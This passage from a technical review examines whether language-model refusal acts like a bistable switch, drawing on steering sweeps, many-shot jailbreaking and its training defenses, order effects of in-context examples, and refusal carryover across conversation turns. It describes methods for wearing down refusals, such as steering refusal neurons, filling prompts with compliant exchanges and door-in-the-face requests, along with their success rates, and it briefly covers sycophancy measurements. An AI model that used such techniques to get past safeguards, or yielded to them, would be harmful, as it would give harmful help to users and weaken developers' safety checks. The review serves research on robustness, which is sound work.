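| Asked for clarification | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The residual stream had a typical length of 12.1 at the steered layer, so the strongest setting had a *g* of about 1. Raising the rate from 4% to 86% took a change of 18 units in steering strength, one and a half times the length of the residual stream. The replies stayed fluent at both extremes, so collapse did not distort the curve. With only 50 requests, each rate near the middle has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is too large to tell a sigmoid from a straight line over most of the range. The average shows no sign of a sudden jump.

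Gupta and Shenk (2026) report much smoother data in *Time in the Residual Stream*, which studies how seven models represent whether a situation concerns the near or distant future. They raised a steering coefficient from 0 to 1 in ten steps and fitted a sigmoid to the result at each layer. The fits were almost perfect, with a median *R*² of 0.99999 over 468 curves.

The sigmoids were steeper in later layers. For prompts that named a time, such as "this afternoon" or "in a decade", the median steepness rose from 10.7 in the first quarter of the layers to 34.1 in the last. At a steepness of 10.7, the probability of a long horizon goes from 10% to 90% over 0.41 units of the coefficient, compared with 0.13 units at a steepness of 34.1.

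This probability came from a linear probe at the final layer, not from the model's written output. If the remaining layers passed on the steering in proportion to its size, the probe's own sigmoid would produce a perfect fit whatever the model went on to do. The near-perfect fit is therefore weak evidence about how models make choices. The increase in steepness is more informative because it shows that the same model's response can look soft or sharp depending on where researchers steer it.

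Steepness is also hard to compare between models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and found a steeper response in a Qwen model than in a Gemma model. But a curve plotted against raw steering strength can look steeper just because the model's activations are smaller. Across Pinto's models, midpoints in chat ranged from about 5 to 2,320, a 479-fold spread. Dividing each midpoint by the length of the model's residual stream reduced the spread to 22-fold.

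### A cliff beneath the soft average

Although refusal changed gradually on average as steering grew stronger, Liu argues that each flip is abrupt. The main example is a neuron in Qwen2.5 3B. Steering it at doses up to 10 stopped no refusals on 24 prompts. The effect appeared between 10 and 18, and a dose of 50 stopped 13 refusals. A dose of 50 in the opposite direction stopped 4. Liu takes the lack of effect at low doses as evidence that steering must push the model across a boundary, rather than gradually weakening refusal.

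These counts are weaker evidence of a sharp threshold than they appear. If the true rate at a dose of 10 were 5%, a sample of 24 prompts would still show no flips 29% of the time. The developers of these models trained them to refuse such prompts, so the log-odds of refusal probably start far above zero. Liu also used greedy decoding, so even a smooth fall in the log-odds would not change the output until they had fallen far enough. And at five times the dose that had no effect, steering the neuron still failed to flip 11 of the 24 prompts, so the change was spread over a wide range of doses.

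Liu also looked for small effects using a continuous measure based on how far activations moved along the refusal direction. At low doses in Qwen2.5 3B, neurons that could stop refusals scored 0.16 on average, and random neurons from the same layers scored 0.13. This is better evidence of an abrupt change in refusal than the counts are, because greedy decoding does not hide small changes in activations. However, Liu did not test the gap between the scores of competing tokens, which is the measure closest to the log-odds of refusal.

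The abrupt change and the gradual average are compatible if prompts flip abruptly, as frog eggs do, but at different steering strengths. An average can also hide prompts on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found that standard steering vectors do this on many inputs, and traced the problem to a small component of the vector to which the model's output is unusually sensitive. Removing that component barely changed the vector, which kept a cosine similarity above 0.974 with the original.

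Measuring each prompt's log-odds of refusal at closely spaced steering strengths would show whether the abrupt flips come from a threshold inside the model. They do if the log-odds barely move and then jump, whereas greedy decoding is enough to explain the flips if the log-odds change steadily.

### What one-way sweeps leave out

Even an abrupt change in refusal as steering gets stronger would not show that refusal is bistable, because a response can be steep without depending on earlier steering. The sweeps could not have revealed this dependence, called hysteresis, since the researchers tested each strength in a separate run. Liu did stop the steering partway through some replies, for both refusal and the harmless switches, but these release tests do not trace how the response changes as the strength falls.

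Timing is another possible sign of bistability, and one-way sweeps can measure it. Liu counted how many tokens Qwen3 4B wrote before it switched from English to Chinese. As cos θ rose from 0.20 to 0.28, the delay fell from 96 tokens to 24, 8, 3 and 1. Below about 0.18, the model did not switch. A bistable system also slows down near its threshold, but its delay should scale with the inverse square root of the distance from that threshold. With a threshold at 0.18, the distance grew fivefold, so the delay should have fallen to a little under half. It fell 96-fold. Liu interprets the pattern as a continuous transition without hysteresis. A simpler possibility is that changing language is easier at some points in a text than at others, and under weaker steering the model takes longer to reach a point where it can switch.

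A search of preprints posted since 2025 found no experiment that raised steering strength and then lowered it step by step while tracking refusal. The closest was *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026), which varied steering strength in a small Qwen model that received its own continuous output as input. It traced the strengths at which the system's long-run behaviour changed, but that behaviour was not refusal.

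An up-and-down sweep on refusal would have to stay within the control window, where steering is strong enough to flip the model's replies but not so strong that the text becomes nonsense. Any nonsense written at the top of the sweep would stay in the conversation on the way down. It could change later replies by itself, creating a gap between the upward and downward curves that would look like hysteresis. For the layer 27 neuron in Llama, the usable range of cos θ is only about 0.47 to 0.68, so the sweep would need small steps and a fluency check at each one.

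## How behaviour shifts as examples accumulate in the prompt

Text in a prompt can change a model's behaviour much as steering does. If the prompt contains examples of an assistant answering in a certain way, the model tends to answer the next question the same way. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model picks up the pattern without any change to its weights. Experimenters can raise the number of examples in steps, as they can with steering strength, and one group has varied both together.

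### The many-shot power law

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled prompts with invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with requests it should have refused. Five such examples had no effect on how Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, replied to a final harmful request, but 256 consistently produced harmful replies.

The probabilities behind those replies changed more steadily. Anil and colleagues measured the negative logarithm of the probability of a harmful reply, which is large when the reply is unlikely and falls to 0 when it is certain. On average, it followed a power law:

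−log(probability) = *Cn*^(−α) + *K*

Here *n* is the number of examples, *C* sets how unlikely the reply is at the start, α sets how fast the examples take effect, and *K* is the level at which the curve flattens out. Suppose the reply is a single word, with *C* = 5, α = 0.5 and *K* = 0. Its probability is 0.7% with one example, 8% with 4, 29% with 16, 54% with 64 and 73% with 256. The probability rises gradually because each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the negative logarithm of the probability.

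Power laws also described how models learned harmless tasks from examples, so the effect on refusal probably comes from in-context learning in general. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from the examples.

More recent models resist many-shot jailbreaks better. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that with 256 examples in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful replies 10.7% of the time and DeepSeek V3 did so 12.1% of the time.

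### How training moved the curve

Developers could try to raise *C*, so that harmful replies start out less likely, or to lower α, so that each example matters less. With α = 0.5, doubling *C* quadruples the number of examples needed to reach a given probability, but a long enough prompt can still reach it.

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary supervised and reinforcement training raised the starting point and left α about the same. Training the model specifically to give harmless replies to such prompts had the same result. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that this training "merely delayed" the harmful replies.

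Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a better result with Llama 3.1 8B in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They trained it on about 4,000 texts, a mixture of normal conversations and prompts in which the assistant behaved badly many times and then answered properly. Before training, insulting replies became more likely as examples of insults accumulated. After training, their likelihood stayed flat (the slope on a logarithmic scale went from −0.013 to 0.001). On one set of harmful questions, the slope shrank but did not disappear. With the longest prompts that fitted, up to 48 examples, the trained model almost never gave an inappropriate reply. It also refused fewer harmless requests than it had before training.

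The two studies may disagree because their training prompts differed in length. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with up to 10 examples and tested on prompts with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with up to 65, more than they used in any test. Their model may have learned to ignore bad examples only at the prompt lengths used in its training.

In biological terms, raising *C* moves a threshold, while flattening the curve makes the process less sensitive to a disturbance. Ackerman and Panickssery's result is therefore a modest case of canalization against one kind of disturbance, over the range they tested.

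### Examples as evidence

One explanation for these curves is that a model treats each example as evidence about which kind of text it is continuing. Under Bayes' theorem, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose the odds that the assistant in the text is harmful start at 1 to 403, a log-odds of −6, and each example doubles them. The odds pass 1 to 1 at the ninth example. Going from a probability of 10% to 90% takes an 81-fold increase in the odds, or between six and seven examples, so the probability can change abruptly even though each example multiplies the odds by the same factor.

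*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a formula and fitted it to real models, including Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that made it an assistant. The training had lowered the starting odds of harmful behaviour, but the belief inferred from the formula still rose to its maximum with enough examples. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding that training moved the starting point.

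Arora and colleagues accept that curves with no Bayesian basis fit as well as the Bayesian formula, so the formula's good fit does not show that models reason in a Bayesian way. Across seven models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the formula had an average error of 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.164 and 0.168 for two versions of the power law.

### Adding steering to the examples

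*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) extended the Bayesian account to include activation steering. The researchers studied whether a model answers questions as a certain persona would. Their formula for the log-odds of the persona's answer has three parts.

The starting log-odds, before any examples or steering, is a constant *b*. It is negative for behaviour that training has suppressed.

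To match the power laws in earlier work, Bigelow and colleagues assume that each example adds less evidence than the one before. If the *n*th example adds an amount proportional to *n*^(−α), the total from *N* examples grows roughly as *N*^(1−α), rather than in proportion to *N* as it would if every example counted equally. They therefore write the evidence as γ*N*^(1−α), where γ sets its strength.

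Steering adds *am*, where *m* is the steering strength and *a* is a constant. This follows if the model represents the persona along a single direction and reads it with a sigmoid. The shift is the same whatever the prompt contains, so Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change to the model's prior belief. Together,

log-odds = *am* + *b* + γ*N*^(1−α)

The persona's answer becomes the more likely one when the log-odds pass 0. Solving for *N* gives the crossover point:

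*N*\* = [−(*am* + *b*)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

The test of the formula used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, one for each persona: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say. The persona's answer was "Yes" to half the questions and "No" to the other half, so a general tendency to agree would not count as adopting the persona.

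In their main experiments, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B between 0 and 128 examples, all with the persona's answer. They tested 25 example counts at each of 29 steering strengths. For each of the 725 combinations, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 randomly chosen sets of examples. They then fitted the four constants without the data from a few neighbouring steering strengths, and predicted the results for those strengths.

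The predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The predicted and measured crossover points had a correlation of 0.97. Results were similar in Qwen 2.5 7B (0.98 for the probabilities and 0.91 for the crossover points) and Gemma 2 9B (0.97 for both). In Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation for the probabilities was also 0.98, although this larger model adopted the personas after only a few examples.

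### A sudden switch with one output per input

Take *b* = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, values chosen for illustration. Without steering, the log-odds are 1.5√*N* − 6:

| Examples | 0 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −6 | −3 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Probability | 0.2% | 5% | 18% | 50% | 82% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Probability with a steering term of +2 | 2% | 27% | 62% | 88% | 97% | 99.3% | 99.97% |

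The log-odds of the persona's answer rise smoothly with the number of examples, and each number of examples has exactly one probability. With greedy decoding, though, the model would reject the answer at 15 examples and give it at 17, so an observer who saw only the answers might mistake the crossover for a change of state.

A steering term of +2 moves the crossover from 16 examples to about 7, because (4/1.5)² ≈ 7.1, and a term of −2 moves it to about 28. The sigmoid is steep near the crossover and flat at both ends, so a small change in the steering term or the number of examples can substantially change the model's behaviour near the crossover. The +2 term raises the probability by 44 percentage points at 9 examples but by less than one at 64.

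The formula also predicts that more strongly suppressed behaviour will return more abruptly. With *b* = −6, the probability rises from 10% to 90% between about 6 and 30 examples. This is nearly a fivefold increase in examples and corresponds to a Hill coefficient of about 2.9, close to haemoglobin's. With *b* = −12, the crossover moves to 64 examples, and the same rise occurs between about 43 and 90 examples. The number of examples only doubles, which corresponds to a Hill coefficient of about 6. A well-trained model might therefore refuse through a long series of examples and then comply quite suddenly, even without bistability.

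### What the fit leaves open

A correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence for a smooth curve than it appears, because most of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and any curve that rises in about the right place will correlate well with them. Even a curve that jumps straight from 0 to 1 at 16 examples would have a correlation of 0.96 with the smooth curve in the table, over the 25 example counts that Bigelow and colleagues used.

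The fit also describes averages over 100 sets of examples. As with the batches of frog eggs, a smooth average could hide abrupt switches at different points. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their formula fits averages better than raw data. The probabilities for individual prompts near the crossover would be more informative, especially with the final question held fixed. The smooth curve describes single prompts too if these probabilities cluster around 50%, but it hides a sharper change if they split into a high group and a low group.

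Measurements of activations suggest a gradual change. Chen and colleagues placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activation at the end of the request in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In a two-dimensional PCA projection, the activations moved steadily from the region of harmful prompts towards that of harmless ones as the number of examples grew, and the clusters for 2, 4 and 8 examples lay in order between those for 1 and 16. A bistable system would tend to leave the space between its two states empty. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports something comparable for personas: activations shifted towards a persona's direction as its statements accumulated.

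It is unclear how far the formula applies to refusal, because agreeing with a psychopathic statement takes one word, while complying with a dangerous request takes a long answer that the model could abandon partway through. Outside the five personas, the formula predicted how a model learned to use scrambled labels for the mood of financial news (correlation 0.96) and how it adopted traits it already tended to show, such as an interest in science (0.87). But most of the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and another small model, Phi-4-mini, did not respond clearly to steering. The formula also failed under strong steering, when probabilities drifted towards 50% regardless of how many examples the prompt contained.

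None of these experiments included the feedback that bistability requires, because the researchers fixed every example in advance and never added the model's answers to later prompts.

### Testing for memory by changing the order

An experimenter can test for hysteresis by giving the model the same mix of compliant and refusing examples in opposite orders and comparing its behaviour. Adding examples and then deleting them cannot test for it, because deleting them restores an earlier prompt, and therefore the earlier probability of compliance, whatever the mechanism.

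Bigelow and colleagues' derivation also covers mixed examples. The evidence is then γ*N*^(−α) multiplied by the difference between the number of examples that match the behaviour and the number that oppose it, so the order of the examples doesn't matter. With the same illustrative values, 12 compliant examples and 4 refusals add 1.5 × 8/4 = 3 to the log-odds, which brings the probability of complying to 5%.

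A bistable system would behave differently, because its response to the same final request could depend on the order of the examples. In the equation for a switch with memory, with feedback β = 1.8, suppose that compliant examples hold the input at 0.20, refusals hold it at 0.05, and the final request sets it to 0.12. If each run of examples is long enough, the system ends in the low state, at 0.17, when the refusals come second, and in the high state, at 1.13, when the compliant examples come second.

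Order can also matter without bistability. Suppose the *n*th example shifts the log-odds of complying by a fixed amount proportional to *n*^(−α), upward if the example is compliant and downward if it is a refusal. Twelve compliant examples followed by four refusals then give a log-odds of −1.6, or a 17% chance of complying. Four refusals followed by twelve compliant examples give −6, or 0.2%. When all the examples agree, as they did in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, this model predicts the same curve as their formula, so their results cannot show whether order matters.

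Adding identical text to the end of both versions helps but does not settle the question. If the model gives more weight to recent examples, the difference fades. For instance, if each later example reduces the weight of earlier ones by 10%, 20 more examples shrink the gap in log-odds to 12% of its original size. But if early examples keep extra weight, as in the calculation above, the gap never closes, even though the system has only one stable state.

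Steering could distinguish these explanations. If the effects of position and steering simply add up, swapping the order changes the log-odds by the same amount at every steering strength. In a bistable system, order matters only between the two thresholds. In the equation, a final input of 0.20 leads to the high state in either order, and 0.05 leads to the low state. An experimenter could repeat the swap at several steering strengths and check whether the gap in log-odds stays constant or appears only within a limited range. Neither Bigelow and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tried this.

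### How much order matters in practice

The best evidence on refusal comes from Chen and colleagues, who added one example of a refusal to 32 harmful examples in prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. On one set of requests, the model complied 58.0% of the time when the refusal came at the start and 42.5% when it came in the middle. On another set, the rates were 69.0% and 51.2%. Refusal therefore depends on order, and a more recent refusal has a stronger effect. (Putting the refusal after the final request cut compliance to about 4%, but the harmful request was then no longer the last one in the prompt, so more than the order had changed.)

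Giving extra weight to recent text is enough to explain this, though models show the opposite bias on other tasks. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that when models answered questions from documents that contradicted one another, the earliest text had a disproportionate influence.

Order matters much less in some settings. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), shuffling the examples for simple classification and regression tasks changed a model's error by only about 11% of its average. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) trained a transformer to imitate Bayesian inference, and shuffling 20 examples barely changed the transformer's predictions. Transformers can therefore learn to ignore order almost completely, even though they process text from beginning to end.

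Whether a model should ignore the order of examples depends on the task. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) trained models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments and shuffled the earlier trials 50 times for each prediction. When the trials were independent, the trained models' predictions hardly changed, which is the right behaviour. But when each trial depends on the previous answer, a good model should be sensitive to order. Conversations are more like the second case, because a user's latest messages are often a better guide to what the user wants now.

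In the strictest Bayesian account, a model treats examples as interchangeable evidence, so any effect of their order rules that account out. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) makes this point but adds that a model's predictions can still stay close to the Bayesian ones. The formula with steering could therefore remain a good approximation for refusal, even though Chen and colleagues found that order matters.

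A test of how example order affects refusal would change only the order. *Order Matters* (2025) shuffles a fixed set of examples to separate the effect of order from the effect of which examples the prompt contains. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) moves a single piece of evidence among four positions in a list of ten, keeping the neutral items around it in the same order. A similar test of refusal could move one exchange in which the model complies with a harmful request among a set of harmless exchanges.

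In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to a full reversal of evidence. They trained small transformers to predict a mathematical function's outputs from examples, then switched functions partway through the prompt. Seeing examples of a linear function first made the models worse at predicting a quadratic one, and more linear examples increased the error. Further quadratic examples reduced it, with diminishing returns.

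A bistable system would keep following the old function until the new evidence reached a threshold, and then switch. The models' gradual recovery looks more like old evidence losing its influence. However, each published point is an average of 1,000 trials, so abrupt switches at different moments could appear as a gradual change. Models trained on one function and then the other recovered fastest, while those trained on both in random order were the least robust. The researchers caution that their results do not carry over directly to large language models.

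## Whether one refusal makes the next more likely

In an ordinary conversation, the model's own replies become part of its later input, unlike in a prompt filled with prepared examples. If refusing one request makes a model more likely to refuse the next, this feedback could keep it refusing long after the request that prompted the first refusal.

### Whether leaving a mode is harder than entering it

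Kelly (2026), in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, a philosophical paper that proposes a test but reports no results, asks whether it takes a stronger push to get a model out of a behavioural mode than into it. Refusing, apologising and writing formally are all modes in this sense. Kelly would train a probe to read from the activations how far the model is in a mode, then find the shortest steering vector that moves the reading across a set threshold in each direction. The length needed to leave the mode, divided by the length needed to enter it, is the asymmetry coefficient. Four explanations of why a mode persists make different predictions:

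| Explanation | Asymmetry coefficient | How the mode ends under steering |
|---|---|---|
| Each token simply depends on the text so far | About 1 | Smoothly |
| Training reinforced entering some modes more than leaving them | Above 1, for those modes only | Smoothly |
| The model's own output reinforces itself | Above 1 | Gradually |
| The model is in a basin | Above 1, even for neutral modes such as formality | It holds, then gives way suddenly |

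However, the coefficient is a poor measure of bistability. In the two-valley landscape *x*⁴/4 − *x*²/2 − *sx*, with *s* = 0, leaving the right valley and entering it each take a push of 0.385, so the coefficient is 1 even though the system is bistable. If the prompt sets *s* to 0.2, leaving takes 0.585 and entering takes 0.185, so the coefficient rises to 3.2. It mostly reflects which valley the prompt pushes the system toward. This system also jumps in both directions, whereas Kelly expects a basin to produce a smooth entry and a sudden exit.

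Kelly considers path dependence the strongest test. The experimenter would bring a model to the same behaviour by two routes, in matched contexts, and compare how hard it is to push the model out of that behaviour after each. If the whole text and the stored keys and values are identical, the route cannot matter, so a difference can appear only if the earlier parts of the conversations differ. A model whose replies reinforce each other would then also show a difference. Kelly treats such self-reinforcement as a rival explanation to basins, but if it is strong enough it can create two stable states, as Mos does in frog eggs.

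### Counting how often refusals repeat

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how often a behaviour repeats from one turn to the next. For refusal, they used two public sets of risky questions, SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer. They sorted each set so that every question was followed by the most similar one remaining, then asked a model consecutive questions from the sorted list one at a time, keeping its replies in the conversation. They ran 100 conversations of 20 turns for each question set on each of three open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. Each of these conversations opened with a prewritten exchange in which the assistant replied, "I refuse to answer that question."

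They then treated each conversation as a two-state Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state. For SORRY-Bench, averaged over the models, the chances were:

| Previous reply | Next reply refuses | Next reply complies |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 90% | 10% |
| Complied | 33% | 67% |

The trace is the sum of the two chances of staying in the same state, here 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. If the previous reply made no difference, both rows would be the same and the trace would be 1. For example, a model that always had a 77% chance of refusing would have a trace of 0.77 + 0.23 = 1. The excess over 1 equals the refusal rate after a refusal minus the refusal rate after compliance, here 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57, or 57 percentage points.

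The trace for Do-Not-Answer was 1.59. The same models had lower traces for sycophancy (1.33 when the user had suggested a correct answer and 1.14 when the suggestion was wrong) and for false answers to factual questions (1.12 and 1.13). Simhi and colleagues conclude that refusal has the strongest carryover of the three behaviours.

The earlier formula for carryover puts the log-odds of refusing at *a* + *k* after a refusal and *a* − *k* after compliance. From the SORRY-Bench figures, *a* is about 0.7 and *k* is about 1.5. With these values, runs of refusals would last ten turns on average, and runs of compliance three.

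### How quickly the effect fades

In a two-state Markov chain, each further turn multiplies the remaining gap by the trace minus 1. A gap of 0.57 after one turn shrinks to 0.32 after two, 0.19 after three and 0.06 after five. For SORRY-Bench, the chain implies these chances of refusing:

| Turns later | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from a refusal | 90% | 84% | 81% | 78% | 77% |
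| Starting from compliance | 33% | 52% | 63% | 72% | 76% |

After five turns, the model's starting state has little effect. By comparison, the bacteria in Ozbudak and colleagues' experiment still reflected their starting state after 20 hours of growth.

The calculation assumes that only the latest reply matters. Simhi and colleagues checked this by comparing runs of two or three refusals with runs in which the earliest reply was compliant. Earlier replies also had a small effect, so the influence of a refusal may fade somewhat more slowly than in the table.

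A fading effect does not rule out bistability either. The models used greedy decoding, so they switched between refusing and complying because the question changed, not by chance. This is like giving a frog egg a new dose of hormone every few minutes and counting how often it changes state. Large enough changes in the input will flip even a bistable switch. To show whether the state lasts, an experiment would have to repeat the same borderline request or use requests equally close to the border.

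### Similar questions get similar answers

Sorting the questions by similarity is a more serious problem, because it would make even a model with no memory refuse in runs. Suppose a model refuses 90% of questions about weapons and 10% of questions about health, regardless of its earlier answers. If half the questions are about each topic and neighbouring questions always share a topic, a refusal probably means that the topic is weapons, so the next question is probably about weapons too. The chance of refusing after a refusal is 82%, and so is the chance of complying after complying. These add up to a trace of 1.64, which is higher than Simhi and colleagues found for refusal, even though there is no carryover.

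When they shuffled the questions so that neighbours were unrelated, the traces for refusal fell from 1.57 to 1.09 and from 1.59 to 1.04. They interpret this as a sign that carryover needs a coherent conversation. That is possible, but a model with no memory would show the same fall, because shuffling removes the link between the topics of neighbouring questions. Alternating between two topics gave results similar to shuffling, which both explanations also predict.

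Holding the question fixed separates the two explanations better. Simhi and colleagues cut the pool from 5,000 questions to 200, so that the same question came up in several conversations with Llama 3.1 8B. They then compared the model's replies after a refusal with its replies after compliance, using only questions that had appeared after both. The chance of refusing again after a refusal and the chance of complying again after compliance now added up to 1.17 for SORRY-Bench and 1.05 for Do-Not-Answer. The sum would be 1 if the previous reply made no difference. (The published table seems to have its two row labels swapped, which does not change the sums.) An excess of 0.17 shrinks to 0.03 within two turns.

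Refusal no longer stands out in this comparison either. The sums for sycophancy were 1.20 and 1.13, so the strong carryover reported for refusal may largely reflect how closely refusals follow topics. But the control covers only one model, the figures have no margins of error, and the selected questions may be unusually sensitive to history. For most questions that came up more than once, the history made no difference to whether Llama refused. In the main sorted conversations, it refused in one conversation and complied in another for only 9.7% of these questions in SORRY-Bench and 16.4% in Do-Not-Answer, compared with 7.7% and 17.4% in the shuffled conversations.

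Even this control does not isolate the effect of the model's own replies, because the requests it refused were different from the ones it complied with. A dangerous request can make the next one look suspicious however the model replied.

The method of detecting refusals could add to the apparent runs. Simhi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list, which included common words such as "don't". A check of 900 replies across the three behaviours found that 6.5% were labelled wrongly. Random errors would lower the trace, but errors could also come in runs because similar questions tend to get similarly worded replies.

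### The angle between refusing and complying

Simhi and colleagues argue that the persistence has a counterpart in the models' activations, which they call a geometric trap. They recorded the activation at the first token of each reply, averaged these activations separately for refusing and complying replies, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle ranged from 34° to 67° for refusal, depending on the model and question set, but only from 6° to 14° for false answers. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, the angle and the trace had a rank correlation of 0.78.

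The correlation depends heavily on differences between the three behaviours. The points form separate clusters, with refusal high on both measures and false answers low on both. One simple reason the angle is large for refusal is that the first token of a refusal usually differs from that of an answer, while a false answer can begin exactly like a true one.

The shuffled conversations test the trap directly. In Llama, the angle for SORRY-Bench was 67° with sorted questions and 69° with shuffled ones, but shuffling lowered the traces, averaged over the models, almost to 1. So a wide angle is not enough to hold a model in one state. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that their correlation does not establish a cause.

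They also found that when a model changed from refusing to complying, or back, its activation typically moved through only 74% to 94% of the angle between the averages, which might mean the earlier state still affected it. Borderline questions could also explain this. In a sorted list, a model is most likely to change its behaviour at a question near the border, and the activation for such a question would fall short of the average in any conversation.

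### The same request after different histories

In a later experiment, Jordan (2026) chose the history in advance instead of waiting for the model to produce it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tested a technique from social psychology that relies on people being more willing to grant a request when they have just turned down a larger one. Nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered 60 questions that asked for a harsh opinion, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about problems it has long known about.

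Each model received every question on its own, after an unrelated request designed to be refused, after a factual question on the same topic, and after a larger version of the same request. The larger version asked the model to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagreed a fool. Each combination ran ten times, and a reply counted as compliant only if two judge models agreed that it was. The table gives the percentage of compliant replies:

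| Model | Asked directly | After an unrelated refusal | After a factual question | After the larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 27.2 | 44.0 | 10.8 | 65.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 18.3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 5.7 | 16.3 | 0.3 | 32.7 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.0 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 36.3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 30.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 59.2 | 35.3 | 41.0 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.8 | 33.0 | 11.5 | 49.7 |
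| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 10.2 |

(The figures for factual questions come from a separate run, in which the rates for direct questions differed by up to about two points.)

On these questions, an unrelated refusal clearly made five models less compliant, by 12 to 31 percentage points. It made Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 more compliant and had no clear effect on Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.

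The drop in the five models may not come from refusing, because answering an innocuous factual question also lowered compliance in all nine models. In GPT-5 mini, it lowered compliance much more than a refusal did. Perhaps any earlier exchange makes these models more reserved about giving a harsh opinion. Only the factual question was on the same topic, so the two conditions differ in more than whether the model refused. Jordan notes that separating the effects would require a condition in which the model answers an unrelated question.

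Every model was more compliant after refusing a related request than after refusing an unrelated one, although the difference was small and uncertain for GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a refusal only made further refusals more likely, especially on the same topic, the models should have been less compliant after the related request.

In results like these, ordinary differences between questions can easily look like carryover. Opus 5 answered the smaller request 42% of the time after refusing the larger version outright, compared with 97% to 98% of the time when it had not refused outright. Treated as a Markov chain, those figures give a trace of about 1.55, close to what Simhi and colleagues found. Yet Opus 5 was more likely to answer the smaller request after an outright refusal than when asked it directly. It was probably more willing to begin with to answer the questions whose larger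 version it partly answered.

### Requests that models really refuse

Jordan also ran six of the models on requests from public test sets, choosing for each model requests that it sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Most were for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. The refused request that came first was from the same category.

The evidence for carryover is stronger here. In all five models tested on at least 20 such requests, an earlier refusal lowered compliance, by about 6 points in Haiku 4.5 and about 28 in Gemini 3 Flash. An earlier question that the model answered made little difference, so models becoming more reluctant after any exchange cannot explain the drop. Opus 5 became about 17 points less compliant on these requests, although it had become more compliant after an unrelated refusal when asked for opinions. These sizes are rough because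 each request ran only once in each condition, and Opus 5 was tested on only 30 requests.

Carryover changes the refusal rate less when a request is plainly harmful. If *k* is 1.5 and the log-odds of refusal are otherwise 6, the model refuses 99.9% of the time after a refusal and 98.9% of the time after compliance. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reports a similarly small change inside a model. Its detector for refusal-related activations fired on 93.0% of harmful requests presented alone and on 89.5% of those that followed a harmless question on the same topic and the model's answer.

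### Replacing the model's own replies

In both Jordan's experiments and Simhi and colleagues' conversations, every refusal follows a request that provoked it, so a model might become more cautious because it has refused or because the user has asked for something dubious. Conversations from safety testing have the same ambiguity. Jordan cites a study by Singhania and colleagues in which the success rate of attacks fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first response was a refusal, but the attackers who were refused at the start may have made more obviously harmful requests.

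Experiments with invented exchanges give some reason to think that earlier replies, and not only earlier requests, affect whether a model complies. Anil and colleagues found that models were more likely to comply after seeing harmful requests paired with compliant replies. Wei and colleagues, in an experiment Jordan also cites, inserted invented refusals and found that attacks succeeded less often. Both experiments included dubious requests, so the requests alone cannot explain the opposite effects.

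The cleaner method is to keep the user's messages and change only the model's replies. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, using tasks such as coding, mathematics and summarising in which the user revealed the instructions over several turns. They took 2,973 finished conversations with five models, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final reply again. The score rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset, they also tried replacements as long as the original replies. These raised the score by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short replacements, so the benefit did not come from shortening the text.

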